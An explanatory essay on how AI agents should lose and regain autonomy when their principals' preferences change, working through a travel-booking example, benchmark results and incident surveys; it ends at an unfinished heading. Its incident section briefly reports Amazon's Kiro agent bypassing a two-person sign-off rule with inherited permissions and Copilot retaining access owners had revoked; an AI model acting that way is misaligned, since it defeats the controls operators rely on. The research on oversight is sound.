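# When an AI agent's objectives change: reducing its autonomy and restoring it

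## What it means for an agent's objective to change

An AI agent is software that acts on someone's behalf, for example by booking flights, buying supplies, editing and running code, or answering customers. The person or organisation whose preferences it should serve is its *principal*. An adaptive agent starts out knowing only some of those preferences and learns more from instructions, corrections and past choices. As the agent's own choices turn out well, the principal usually lets it do more without asking.

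When the principal's preferences change, part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. For a while the agent is less competent than its record suggests, but it keeps all the autonomy it earned through that record.

Most work on making AI systems do what people want leaves out the case where what they want changes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points out that existing techniques model a person's preferences as a single fixed reward function (a rule that scores outcomes) and train the system to maximise it. This is convenient, and may do little harm if an agent does one job and stops. It could do more harm if an agent serves the same principal for a year, because the principal's preferences may change in that time.

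Suppose a firm uses an agent to book business travel. The firm has always valued speed, so the agent has learned to pick direct flights and hotels close to the meeting. Then the firm decides it cares about low cost instead.

### Competence and authority

*Competence* is the probability that the principal would now accept the agent's own choice. *Authority*, or autonomy, is the set of actions the agent may take without asking. The two can change independently, but they are easy to confuse because the principal ordinarily grants more authority as competence grows.

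*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision about how far an agent may operate without its user, separate from the agent's capability. An agent that does very well on benchmarks still has little autonomy if it must consult the user before every action. The paper also distinguishes autonomy from agency, which depends on what the agent's tools allow it to do. Taking away the travel agent's payment card would reduce its agency, while having a manager approve each payment would reduce its autonomy. Both changes reduce what the agent can do without asking, and therefore its authority.

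*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, repeats the distinction and adds that most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't help with the present problem, because they measure neither autonomy nor competence in the sense above. For example, an agent can be excellent at searching fares and still choose a ticket the firm no longer wants.

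Some numbers make this concrete. Say that an acceptable booking is worth 1 to the firm and a wrong one costs 4, because someone has to cancel it, pay the fee and start again. Asking a person costs 0.5 in time and delay. Suppose, to begin with, that the person always answers correctly. Leaving a decision to the principal instead of acting is *deference*, and it is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 per booking. If the agent's competence is p, acting alone is worth on average

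p × 1 − (1 − p) × 4 = 5p − 4.

Before the switch, the agent's competence is 0.95, which makes acting alone worth 0.75. Asking is worth 0.5, so the firm is right to let the agent book alone. After the switch, the agent books exactly as it did the week before, but its competence is now 0.60. It isn't zero because the quick option is also cheap enough on many routes. Acting alone is now worth −1.0, so the firm would do better by 1.5 per booking if the agent asked every time. The break-even point is a competence of 0.9.

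### Whose objective changes

*Preference drift* is any change over time in what the principal wants, gradual or abrupt. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, describe it using two quantities: the user's true preferences at each interaction, which the agent cannot see, and the agent's stored estimate of them. Drift changes the true preferences but not the estimate. In their example, the agent's memory still records that the user likes Coke after the user has switched to Sprite. They call this being "confidently wrong" and contrast it with having no estimate at all, as when an agent meets a new user. An agent with no estimate has a reason to ask before acting, but an agent with a stale one goes ahead because it already seems to have the answer.

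The phrase "an agent's objective changes" can also mean nearly the opposite: the principal's wishes stay the same and the agent departs from them. Researchers call this goal drift. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues gave language-model agents a fixed goal in a simulated stock market and found that all of them strayed to some degree under competing pressures. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found that most newer models kept to their goal until they took over a run in which a weaker agent had already strayed. Holding the agent to its original instructions is the obvious remedy for goal drift, but it is the wrong one for preference drift. For example, a travel agent that never deviates from "book the fastest trip" has no goal drift, but its competence is 0.60.

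Preference drift also differs from a change in the environment. If an airline drops a route or fares double, the firm still wants what it wanted before, but the same actions lead to different results. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, has a standard way to separate the two. The transition dynamics describe what follows from each action, and the reward function describes how good the result is. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review of the field, distinguishes problems in which only the reward function changes from problems in which only the dynamics change, though it notes that researchers often let both change at once.

 

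Carroll and colleagues model the principal's changing preferences directly. Their Dynamic Reward Markov decision process contains states s, actions a and a separate set of values θ, each representing a condition of the person's mind. Each θ has its own reward function Rθ(s, a, s′), which scores the step from state s to state s′. The same booking can therefore score high under the θ for a person who cares most about speed and low under the θ for a person who cares most about economy, even if nothing about the flights has changed. When a fare rises, θ stays the same and the transition probabilities change. The formalism also lets the next θ depend on the agent's action, so an agent may itself cause the preference drift that it then has to track.

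A change in preferences and a change in the market can look alike in a log of complaints. If managers start to reject bookings as too expensive, the firm may have become thriftier, or prices may have gone up. The agent needs to know which happened to decide what to unlearn. If prices rose, it should keep what it learned about the firm's preferences and update what it learned about the market; if preferences changed, it should do the reverse. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026), a survey of agents that adapt through the history in their context without retraining, makes the same point in general terms: a switch in rewards requires the agent to reinterpret feedback, while a shift in dynamics changes the evidence about what each action does.

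### Gradual drift and regime change

A *regime change* is an abrupt and lasting preference drift, after which old evidence about the principal misleads the agent. Every approved direct flight in the travel agent's log, for example, still counts in favour of a preference that the firm no longer has. More experience ordinarily makes an agent better, but here a longer log of old approvals makes the mistake harder to correct. Run and Ding note that the old evidence can become useful again if an earlier regime returns, which is one reason to set it aside instead of deleting it.

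Research on data streams offers exact definitions of abrupt and gradual change. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines a drift by its start and end points, and its width as the distance between them. An abrupt drift has a width of zero, while a gradual drift has a positive width, over which the old and new patterns coexist and the new one appears increasingly often. If the travel firm announces its new policy to everyone on a Monday, the width is zero. If the policy spreads department by department, the drift is gradual and the agent receives mixed signals for months.

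The same framework distinguishes real drift, in which the right answer to the same input changes, from virtual drift, in which only the mix of inputs changes. If staff start flying to Asia more often, the drift is virtual. It is real if the firm now wants a different ticket for the same trip, and detecting that typically requires labelled data, so someone has to judge the bookings.

It is not entirely clear how often people's preferences change. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a benchmark for personalised assistants, traces 1,554 sustained patterns of interest in real engagement data. Users kept returning to the same category in 77% of them, interest faded in 13%, and a new interest grew in 8%. This suggests that preferences are usually stable but change often enough to plan for. However, engagement is only a proxy for preference, since someone who stops reading about mortgages may have bought a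 house. The benchmark also treats sudden bursts of interest as ambiguous, because they could reflect a passing need or the start of a lasting interest.

*PEARL* (2026), which proposes a method for selective forgetting, assumes that real drift is usually gradual, with a period of rapid change before preferences settle. Its test reverses the preferences of 75% of simulated users over three rounds of training, then keeps them fixed for seven more. This is a plausible modelling choice. The travel firm's overnight switch is a simpler version of the same pattern. The settling matters most, because if the firm's preferences kept changing, the agent would have nothing stable to recover to.

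### What counts as recovery

The *baseline* is the agent's level of competence and authority before the change, with competence judged by the principal's current preferences. For the travel agent, that means a 0.95 chance that the firm accepts a booking under its current preferences, and the freedom to book alone. Restoring the agent's old behaviour would not restore this baseline. Last month's copy of the agent would pick direct flights as reliably as before, but the firm would now accept only 60 bookings in 100.

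Liang and colleagues score their agents this way, counting an error whenever the agent's action differs from the best action under the user's true preferences at that moment. The standard for judging the agent therefore changes when the user's preferences change.

*Recovery time* is the number of decisions between the change and the return to baseline. It must be counted separately for the agent's competence and its autonomy, because one can recover before the other. The agent may relearn the firm's preferences fairly quickly but keep asking permission for a long time because nobody has yet seen enough good bookings to trust it. Or a manager who is tired of approving hotel rooms may hand authority back when competence is still at 0.70 and acting alone is worth −0.5 per booking.

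### From the change to restoration

An agent's objective may change instantly and leave no trace in the agent's records. For a while afterwards, the agent is less competent but keeps the same authority, and the loss goes unnoticed. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of agents in long-term interactions with users, examines one user whose dietary preferences drift over a series of tasks. One of the memory systems tested retrieves past records that resemble the current request. When a request matched an old record, such as one about spicy Sichuan food, the retrieved material could mislead the agent. Over the user's 20 tasks, this system earned 0.18 less reward than a rival memory system. Stale records were only part of the reason, since *VitaBench 2.0* attributes most of the gap to relevant memories that the system held but failed to retrieve, and the result comes from a single user. Still,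 the case illustrates how the loss can go unnoticed, because the agent still finds records that seem relevant and acts on them.

This period ends when a person or a monitoring program notices the change. The *detection delay* is the number of decisions the agent makes between the change and its detection. In the travel example, each of those decisions leaves the firm 1.5 worse off than asking would, so a delay of 20 bookings leaves it 30 worse off. Someone must then judge whether the agent should follow the new preference, since a surprising instruction may reflect a new policy or only one manager's passing mood.

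*Contraction* means reducing the agent's authority by narrowing its actions or requiring approval. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026), a proposal for turning an agent's repeated tasks into fixed routines, does this by shrinking the range of cases that a routine handles and sending the rest back up a level. Either a drift detector or a human can trigger the change. Under this design, reducing autonomy needs no authorisation, and the agent never sets its own autonomy.

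| Stage | Competence | Authority | Worth per booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.95 | Books alone | 0.75 |
| Unnoticed loss | 0.60 | Books alone | −1.0 |
| After contraction | 0.60 | Asks every time | 0.5 |
| End of relearning | 0.95 | Asks every time | 0.5 |
| After restoration | 0.95 | Books alone | 0.75 |

Contraction raises the value of a booking from −1.0 to 0.5 before the agent has learned anything. Relearning then raises competence, as the agent revises its estimate from answers and corrections, but the firm gains nothing from this while the agent still asks about every trip. It gains only with *restoration*, the return of authority after a contraction. Needless questions reduce the value of each booking between the end of relearning and restoration by 0.25. Six such bookings together lose the firm only as much as one booking during the unnoticed loss.

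### Evidence from recorded incidents

Deployed agents fail in ways that resemble these stages. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 documented incidents into 12 kinds of failure. They searched 3,754 records in two public collections of news-reported cases, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, using product names, an "agentic" tag and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They checked each one against its sources and excluded 255, mostly because the system was not an agent or because the harm did not arise between the agent and the people around it.

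They also checked a random sample of 280 records that the searches had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the collection. At that rate, the searches missed well over 200 incidents, roughly one for every three they found, but all 23 fit the existing categories.

One of the two categories that bear on changing preferences is "accumulated behavioral drift", which the researchers found in 56 of the 695 incidents. It covers both agents that depart from their intended role and agents that fail to keep up with what their users currently want. In one case, a Claude agent ran an office vending business for three weeks while customers persuaded it to give away goods and set prices to zero, until the business went broke. This is goal drift, because nobody had stopped wanting a profit. Another case is nearer to preference drift: ChatGPT kept addressing people by first names it had inferred from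 earlier conversations, even when they had switched off memory and personalisation. Because the category includes both kinds of drift, the figure of 56 is not a count of preference drift alone. The two coders also agreed least on this category, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The other category, with 44 incidents, is authority that outgrew or outlived the purpose it was granted for. Microsoft Copilot kept returning cached content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them. Copilot still had access that the owners no longer wanted it to have, which is about as close as any incident in the collection comes to the travel agent's unnoticed loss. In another case, Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated permissions, bypassed a rule that required two people to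 sign off, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for roughly 13 hours. Nobody's preferences had changed in that case, but the agent used existing permissions for a job nobody had intended them for.

One incident can fall into several categories, so the 56 and the 44 do not add up to 100 separate cases. They also do not give a rate, because the collection does not count the agents that ran without trouble, and Wang and colleagues decline to draw any conclusion about prevalence from it. They warn that public records may over-represent severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language journalism, and that failures which organisations catch internally rarely appear. Preference drift is probably more under-reported than most failures. For example, if a travel-booking agent keeps choosing direct flights after a budget cut, the company overspends and a few people complain, but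 journalists do not cover it.

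## How far performance falls and how recovery is measured

Incident records show that agents fail after a change, but not how far their performance falls or how long it takes to recover. To measure both, researchers deliberately change which answers are correct and count an agent's mistakes before and after.

### Why experience can make an agent worse

Suppose the travel firm takes on a second agent on the day it switches from speed to low cost. The new agent has no record of the firm's choices, so it compares the tickets on offer and sometimes picks a cheap one. The experienced agent immediately applies a rule for each route, such as booking the 7 a.m. direct flight from Berlin to Madrid. These rules made it the better agent before the switch, but now they lead it to tickets the firm doesn't want. Its competence falls further if its rules are more precise and it applies them more faithfully.

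An experiment in *PRECEPT* (Shahmansoori, 2026) shows this effect. The PRECEPT framework stores what an agent learns as exact rules, each pairing a set of conditions with the solution that worked. When the same conditions return, the program looks up the rule directly, without using a language model to interpret it. The program halves its confidence in a rule each time the rule fails, and deletes the rule after two failures in a row.

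Shahmansoori compared PRECEPT with improved versions of two earlier designs. Full Reflexion keeps written reflections on its past attempts and retrieves the ones that seem relevant to a new task. ExpeL condenses its experience into general insights. All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

The experiment covered two domains. In logistics, the agent has to choose among four ports when some combination of conditions disrupts a shipment. In integration, it has to choose among 15 services when a connection between two programs fails. Only two of the services work, and they have names like "salesforce-backup", which the model tends to replace with the better-known "salesforce". A scrambling function assigns the right answer to each combination of conditions, so the agent has to learn it by trial and error rather than by reasoning.

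Each agent first trained on every combination three times. Shahmansoori then changed the scrambling function, which altered more than 93% of the correct answers, and gave the agents four more encounters with each combination and up to three retries per task. A control experiment used the same training but did not change the answers. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent solved on the first try.

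| Domain | Agent | No change, 1st encounter | After change, 1st encounter | After change, 4th encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | PRECEPT | 88.5 | 28.3 | 83.3 |
| Logistics | Full Reflexion | 58.0 | 40.0 | 43.8 |
| Logistics | ExpeL | 68.5 | 35.7 | 77.1 |
| Integration | PRECEPT | 100.0 | 37.5 | 60.7 |
| Integration | Full Reflexion | 31.9 | 11.5 | 19.8 |
| Integration | ExpeL | 33.3 | 7.0 | 29.7 |

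PRECEPT performed best when nothing changed but fell furthest, by about 60 points in both domains. In logistics it went from first place to last, and its 28.3% is barely above the 25% expected from guessing randomly among four ports. The 95% confidence intervals at that encounter extend about 20 points either way, so the order of the three agents is uncertain, though there is little doubt about the size of PRECEPT's fall.

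Another of Shahmansoori's experiments includes a near-novice, a PRECEPT agent that trained only once on each combination and was then tested with the same answers. The experienced agent had trained for three rounds on the old answers before they changed. In logistics, the near-novice solved 44.8% of tasks at its first encounter and 100% at its fourth, compared with 28.3% and 83.3% for the experienced agent. In integration, the experienced agent started slightly ahead, at 37.5% to 30.3%, but the near-novice led from the second encounter on and finished at 70.4% to 60.7%. The comparison is rough because the two experiments allowed different numbers of retries and the intervals are wide.

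### How the agents recovered, or didn't

PRECEPT recovered by overwriting its rules. On logistics tasks, it solved 72.7% with retries at the first encounter after the change and 72.7% on the first try at the second encounter, which suggests that one successful retry was usually enough to replace an old rule. Retries at the first encounter solved no additional integration tasks, and the first-try score there stayed at 37.5% in the next round, so the slow part of recovery was finding the new answer.

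An agent with exact rules also has to correct them one at a time, after each one fails. Suppose the travel agent has a rule for each of 50 equally busy routes, and the switch to low cost makes 20 of them wrong, so its competence is the 0.60 given earlier. A rejected ticket to Madrid does not correct the rule for Rome, so the agent makes at least 20 wrong bookings, costing the firm 80, before it has replaced every stale rule.

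Full Reflexion hardly recovered. In logistics its first-try score rose by only 3.8 points over the four encounters, and its success with retries fell from 68.3% to 60.4%. Shahmansoori attributes this to contradictory reflections, because the agent kept notes about the old answers alongside notes about the new failures and had no mechanism for invalidating the old ones. This explanation is plausible and matches the stale preference logs of the travel agent, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from the summary figures. The first-try score reached 64.3% at the third encounter but fell to 43.8% at the fourth, which rests on eight runs instead of ten because of outside technical failures. In integration, Full Reflexion scored only 31.9% even when nothing had changed, partly because the model ignored correct notes. Shahmansoori also writes that the gap between its first-try and eventual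 success widened in logistics, but according to the figures it narrowed from 28.3 points to 16.6.

Measured recovery also depends on the starting point. Shahmansoori's headline result is that PRECEPT gained 55.0 points between the first and fourth logistics encounters. Measuring from the lowest point makes an agent look better the further it fell. ExpeL gained 41.4 points but finished only about six points behind PRECEPT. PRECEPT had not fully recovered to its baseline in either domain after four encounters. ExpeL had in logistics, reaching 77.1% against a baseline of 68.5%, but only because its baseline was 20 points lower than PRECEPT's.

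The right answers in PRECEPT's experiment changed at random, not because a person had changed their mind, so no single fact could explain the failures. When a firm switches its priority from speed to low cost, a manager can explain all the resulting failures in one sentence, and an agent that can generalise could revise many rules together. The experiment therefore probably overstates how long recovery has to take. But it may also understate it, because PRECEPT's agents learned immediately whether each attempt had worked, while a travel agent may wait weeks for a complaint.

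### Goal changes in conversation

*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) contains 315 customer-service tasks in banking, airlines and retail in which the customer's goal changes mid-conversation. A language model plays the customer and works through a fixed list of goals that the agent never sees, for example unlocking a bank card and then disputing a charge.

Goal-shift recovery time is counted in turns from the one where the customer introduces a new goal. There are separate counts for when the agent acknowledges the goal, first uses a relevant tool, and achieves the goal. If the customer introduces the goal at turn 10 and these events happen at turns 12, 13 and 15, the recovery times are 2, 3 and 5. If an event never happens, its recovery time is infinite.

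Rana and colleagues report two other measures. Task success is a weighted average of correct actions (45%), expected behaviour (30%) and information passed to the customer (25%), so an agent gets credit for a half-finished job. Redundancy is the share of tool calls that exactly repeat a call within three turns, or that exceed two calls to the same function in a batch. The table gives their detailed results as percentages for the banking tasks and for the newly written airline and retail tasks.

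| Domain | Model | Task success | Shifts recovered | Shifts transferred to a human | Redundant calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 59.5 | 92.2 | 7.8 | 13.5 |
| Airline | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.9 | 79.2 | 19.8 | 24.1 |
| Airline | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7 | none given | none given | 17.6 |
| Banking | GPT-4o | 51.3 | 79.3 | 20.7 | 61.5 |
| Banking | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.5 | 58.5 | 40.1 | 71.8 |
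| Banking | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.9 | 57.7 | 41.5 | 58.7 |
| Retail | GPT-4o | 50.7 | 88.0 | 12.0 | 89.1 |
| Retail | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 61.6 | 91.8 | 6.7 | 75.9 |
| Retail | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3 | 53.5 | 45.1 | 66.5 |

The abstract of *AgentChangeBench* reports a 48.6% recovery rate for Gemini on airline tasks, but this figure is best disregarded because the detailed results have no such entry and an appendix explains that the researchers ran out of credits for those simulations.

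A shift counts as recovered if the agent acknowledges the new goal and never transfers the customer to a human, even if it doesn't achieve the goal. In every row with figures, the recovered and transferred shares add up to between 98.5% and 100%, so the models almost always acknowledged the change. Their recovery rates differ because some models transferred customers more often than others. Claude had the highest task success in banking, but it recovered from far fewer shifts than GPT-4o because it transferred customers about twice as often.

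An agent whose competence has just fallen may be right to hand over to a human. In one published transcript, a customer asks GPT-4o about limits on wire transfers. The agent finds it has no access to this information and transfers the customer to a human. It's hard to see what else it should have done, but handing the customer over rules out recovery under the benchmark's definition.

Redundancy measures can detect an agent that loses its place and repeats its lookups, but they do not distinguish a pointless repeat from a sensible second check after the customer has said something new. They also do not show whether the shift caused the repetition. Because the simulated customers often announce their new goals, these tasks test whether an agent can follow a change but hardly test whether it can notice one. All three models are at least a year old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current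 models perform.

### Changes that nobody announces

*Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Drift-Bench++, a benchmark that turns existing shopping and customer-service tasks into conversations with a simulated user who explains things badly, has limited patience and may change goals without announcing it. The user might add a requirement, drop one, want grey jeans instead of black, or move to a different task. Each question from the agent uses up some of the user's patience, and a rejected proposal uses up more.

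Three quantities measure adaptation. *Staleness* counts failures in which the agent's result still fits the goal the user has abandoned. *Reaction* measures how long the agent takes to adapt after a shift, but only in episodes that end in success. *Post-shift success* is the probability of success after a shift, with every failure included.

Zhang and colleagues tested eleven methods on a single model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Five of them show the pattern on the shopping tasks. No Ask forbids the agent from asking questions, while Just Ask permits it. BED-LLM chooses questions by how much information they should yield. The Self-Evolving Playbook, one of the team's own reference agents, carries lessons from one task to the next. Belief Graph comes from research on image generation.

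| Method | Staleness (lower is better) | Reaction (lower is faster) | Post-shift success, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Ask | 9.7 | 4.2 | 45.9 |
| Just Ask | 8.4 | 8.6 | 48.8 |
| Belief Graph | 4.4 | 4.8 | 40.8 |
| BED-LLM | 7.8 | 9.1 | 51.6 |
| Self-Evolving Playbook | 8.1 | 10.1 | 53.3 |

Of the eleven methods, Belief Graph had the lowest staleness and the second-fastest reaction, but also the lowest success after a shift. Low staleness doesn't necessarily mean that a method adapted well, because a purchase that suits neither the old goal nor the new one counts as a failure but not as stale. No Ask reacted fastest but had the second-lowest success. Zhang and colleagues point out that better methods can take longer to react because they use turns to find out what the user now wants.

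Asking made a larger difference in customer service, where actions change orders and reservations. In the retail tasks, post-shift success was 33.3% without questions and 56.1% with them. The benefit extended beyond DeepSeek, as agents that asked had higher overall success than No Ask on all five models tested and in every domain.

### Why reaction time can mislead

Reaction time computed only over successes can make an agent that rarely recovers look fast. Suppose a firm tests two travel agents on 100 changes of preference each. Both agents adapt to the 20 easy changes in 2 turns. Agent A never adapts to the other 80, while Agent B adapts to 60 of them in 8 turns each and fails on the remaining 20.

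Agent A's average reaction time is 2 turns. Agent B's is

(20 × 2 + 60 × 8) / 80 = 6.5 turns.

B recovered four times as often as A and was just as quick on every change that A handled. A is more than three times as fast on this measure only because B's average recovery time includes hard cases from which A never recovered.

One remedy is to count each failure as lasting the full length of the test. If the firm gives up after 20 turns, A's average over all 100 changes is (20 × 2 + 80 × 20) / 100 = 16.4 turns, and B's is (520 + 20 × 20) / 100 = 9.2. The result depends on the cut-off, so the firm should choose one close to how long it would wait in practice. Rana and colleagues' infinite times keep the failures visible, but a single infinite value makes an average useless. Anyone who averages those times has to cap them or drop them, and dropping them hides the failures again.

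### Memories that outlast the preference

A single conversation is too short for many stale preferences to build up. *VitaBench 2.0* covers longer histories, with 56 simulated users who have more than 2,000 preferences in total. Between tasks, a preference may appear, disappear or change. The agent has to infer these changes from past conversations and from records of browsing, orders and reviews, many of which are irrelevant.

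The benchmark compares agents that read a user's whole history with agents that rely on memory. A memory system updates its store before each task, and during the task the agent sees only what it retrieves from that store. If an update adds a new preference without removing the old one, a search may still return the outdated record, such as the one about spicy Sichuan food. An agent that reads the whole history can see which preference came later.

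Replacing the full history with a model's own notes helped some models and hurt others. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old and weak model, averaged 0.140 with the full history and 0.231 with its own notes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of the models tested without extended reasoning, fell from 0.456 to 0.427. The share of tasks it completed in all four attempts also fell, from 27% to 21%. These scores cover every kind of task, so they can't distinguish the harm done by outdated memories from the harm done by missing ones.

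### Success is not the same as giving up authority

These tests mostly score whether an agent succeeds, and seldom whether it stopped acting alone while it was wrong, which matters more to the travel firm. Under the firm's formula, acting alone is worth 5p − 4 and asking is worth 0.5. With PRECEPT's first-try success rates in logistics, acting alone would be worth about −2.6, −0.4, −0.2 and 0.2 over the four encounters after the change, or −3.0 in total. Asking each time would be worth 2.0 in total. Even at the fourth encounter, with a success rate of 83.3%, an agent with these stakes should ask, because acting alone is worth more only above 90%.

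Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing this, since their agents can ask before they act. But in the retail tasks, an agent can still succeed if it carries out the abandoned request and then the current one. The researchers allowed this because some wrong actions are irreversible and would otherwise make the new goal impossible, and they rely on staleness to measure the obsolete actions. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but the firm would still pay for both tickets. A test of authority would count the actions an agent takes without asking between the change of objective and the agent's return to baseline, and penalize the wrong ones.

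The same gap appears in research on agents with long-term memory. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works and found that they focus more on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing it or giving it up. A stored preference can silently set the defaults for an agent's next action, and old memories can override fresh evidence because nothing marks them as expired. The survey therefore distinguishes an agent's ability to recall a record from the record's authority to influence an action. An agent with perfect recall can still be unsafe if nothing limits that authority.

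That distinction suggests a test of whether an agent stops applying a preference that has lapsed. The travel firm could tell its agent to stop favouring direct flights, without saying what to favour instead, and some weeks later request a trip from Berlin to Madrid that closely matches the old bookings. The agent's memory would still contain the old preference, and it would pass if it asked what to favour or compared the tickets afresh. The test would also need trips for which a stored preference still holds, because otherwise an agent that ignored its memory would get a perfect score.

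## Detecting the change

An agent cannot observe what its principal wants, so it can drop an outdated preference only when some evidence distinguishes the new situation from the old one. In the travel example, a manager asks for a trip from Berlin to Madrid in the same words before and after the switch, and only people's reactions to the ticket change.

### What the agent can observe

A direct statement is the clearest evidence of a change. If the travel manager writes "from now on, book the cheapest reasonable fare", that one message covers every route. A correction, such as "I'd have taken the later flight with a stopover", shows what she wanted for one booking and suggests a wider rule. If she overrides the agent by cancelling the ticket and booking another without comment, the agent can see what she chose but not why, and the reason may only be that a meeting moved. A complaint shows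 that something went wrong, but it often comes weeks later and doesn't specify what the agent should have done.

*HabitusMem* (2026), a proposed memory system for agents, turns such events into beliefs about the user. In one of its examples, a user who has repeatedly rejected Penfolds wine asks for a bottle without naming a brand. If the memory stored only what the user said and did, the agent would have to work out what the rejections imply. *HabitusMem* instead stores the conclusion as a claim about the user. Drawing the right conclusion takes care, because a gift chosen for a friend reveals little about the user's own taste. Similarly, a manager who overrides a booking for a visiting client may not want bookings for her own staff to change.

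Most bookings draw no reaction, and silence is weak evidence about whether the switch has happened because it is nearly as likely afterwards as before. Suppose travellers complain about one wrong booking in five and never about an acceptable one. They then complain about 1% of bookings before the switch (0.05 × 0.2) and 8% after it (0.40 × 0.2), so they are silent about 99% before and 92% after. An agent that counts silence as approval would estimate its competence after the switch at 0.92, when it is really 0.60. That estimate stays above the break-even point of 0.90, so the agent could go on booking alone indefinitely.

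A person's silence about a topic is stronger evidence of a change if they used to bring it up. *PersonaMem-v3* includes fading interests, which a user may stop mentioning, and so recommends that an agent's memory let an old signal decay when later behaviour stops supporting it. If an employee asked for a hotel gym on every trip for a year and hasn't mentioned one on the last ten, the agent has some reason to think she no longer cares.

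### Asking first and learning from corrections

An obvious safeguard is to have the agent ask whenever it is unsure. Liang and colleagues tested this with a framework called Personalized Agents from Human Feedback (PAHF). A PAHF agent first searches its memory for a relevant preference. If it finds none and the request is ambiguous, it asks the user. It then acts, and if the user corrects the result, it rewrites the memory.

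The researchers compared the full system with an agent that could only ask beforehand, an agent that could only learn from corrections afterwards, and an agent with no memory. They used 40 simulated users for household and office tasks, such as fetching a drink, and 20 for online shopping, where the agent picks one of three products or none. The experiment had four phases:

1. The agents start with empty memories and learn each user's preferences from feedback.
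2. They handle new requests without any feedback.
3. The requests from phase 1 return in the same words, but the users' preferences have changed. One user, Alex, wanted herbal tea when drowsy and now wants an energy drink. Feedback is available again.
4. The agents handle new requests under the changed preferences, again without feedback.

The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed correctly in the two test phases.

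| Agent | Household, phase 2 | Household, phase 4 | Shopping, phase 2 | Shopping, phase 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Asks beforehand only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Learns from corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| PAHF (both) | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

On the household tasks, the agent that asked questions only before acting scored lower than the agent with no memory. Its memory held an answer to almost every request, so it saw no ambiguity and rarely asked, even though it was systematically wrong.

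The shopping result is less clear-cut, because the same agent improved from 34.4% to 56.0% after the change. It probably improved because its memory still had gaps. The products differed in several features and the agent could ask only one question per task, so it would have had plenty left to ask about in phase 3. Even so, it ended 14 points behind PAHF.

Liang and colleagues also prove a general version of the result. An agent that never finds a request ambiguous and ignores all feedback after it acts gets the same information no matter when the principal's preferences change, so it behaves the same way regardless of the timing. If there are two possible actions and the change is equally likely to come at any point in a run of T decisions, the agent makes at least about T/4 mistakes on average, or about 25 in a run of 100.

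An agent that updates after its first error makes at most one mistake per change. This assumes, generously, that one correction tells the agent everything it needs until the next change. The travel agent with 20 stale routes would need up to 20 corrections, unless it could generalise from the first few. The proof also assumes that a correction follows every mistake, which is false when travellers complain about only one wrong booking in five.

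### Open, faint and hidden changes

People don't always announce a change of mind. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 25,006 conversational turns with 250 simulated users in five languages. Each scheduled change of preference is visible, latent or unsignalled. The simulated users have instructions to give concrete details and not to comment on their own habits. For instance, a user who has started reading in the mornings says "I read most of it before six this morning" without mentioning that this is unusual.

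One simulated user, an alumni coordinator in Coventry, normally books three-star hotels. While planning a reunion, she says "we might push the boat out a bit. Not decided." In the next session she asks for a planning checklist and does not mention hotels. By then she prefers four-star hotels, so an assistant that still prices three-star rooms is relying on an outdated preference.

Three language models rated how strongly each turn signalled a change in preference. They found no signal in 70.5% of turns, a weak one in 11.7% and a strong one in 17.8%. Many turns had no signal because the preference had not changed, but an agent that waits for an explicit announcement would still miss the weak signals.

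The benchmark then sorts turns by what the assistant has reason to believe about the user's preference. A preference is *established* if the user has stated it and not contradicted it, *uncertain* if the evidence is ambiguous, and *revised* if it has changed but the user has not yet stated the new one. Human annotators preferred a reply that acted directly on the stored preference in 90.4% of established cases but only 6.2% of revised ones. When eight language models wrote their own replies, they acted mainly on the stored preference in 83% of established cases and 52% of revised ones.

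Failure to recognise the change explains only part of this. The models picked an acceptable reply in 83.5% of revised cases when given four to choose from, two of them acceptable, but only 47.9% of the replies they wrote themselves were acceptable. When Dey and colleagues also gave the models a summary stating which preferences had been revised, the replies improved by less than one percentage point. In four open-weight models, a simple classifier could read the correct state from internal activations 80.5% of the time, against 33.3% by chance, so the models apparently had the information but didn't use it.

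This is a reason to put the detector outside the agent, where an alarm can restrict the agent's actions even if the agent ignores it. Training may also help. On the same four models, a reward that tied the choice of strategy to the state of the preference raised acceptable replies from 55.5% with ordinary reinforcement learning to 65.5%.

Dey and colleagues report their results by state, not by how visible the signals were, so it is unclear how much harder the faint signals were to detect. If the user gives no signal, the agent's mistakes are the only evidence of the change.

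### The cumulative-sum test

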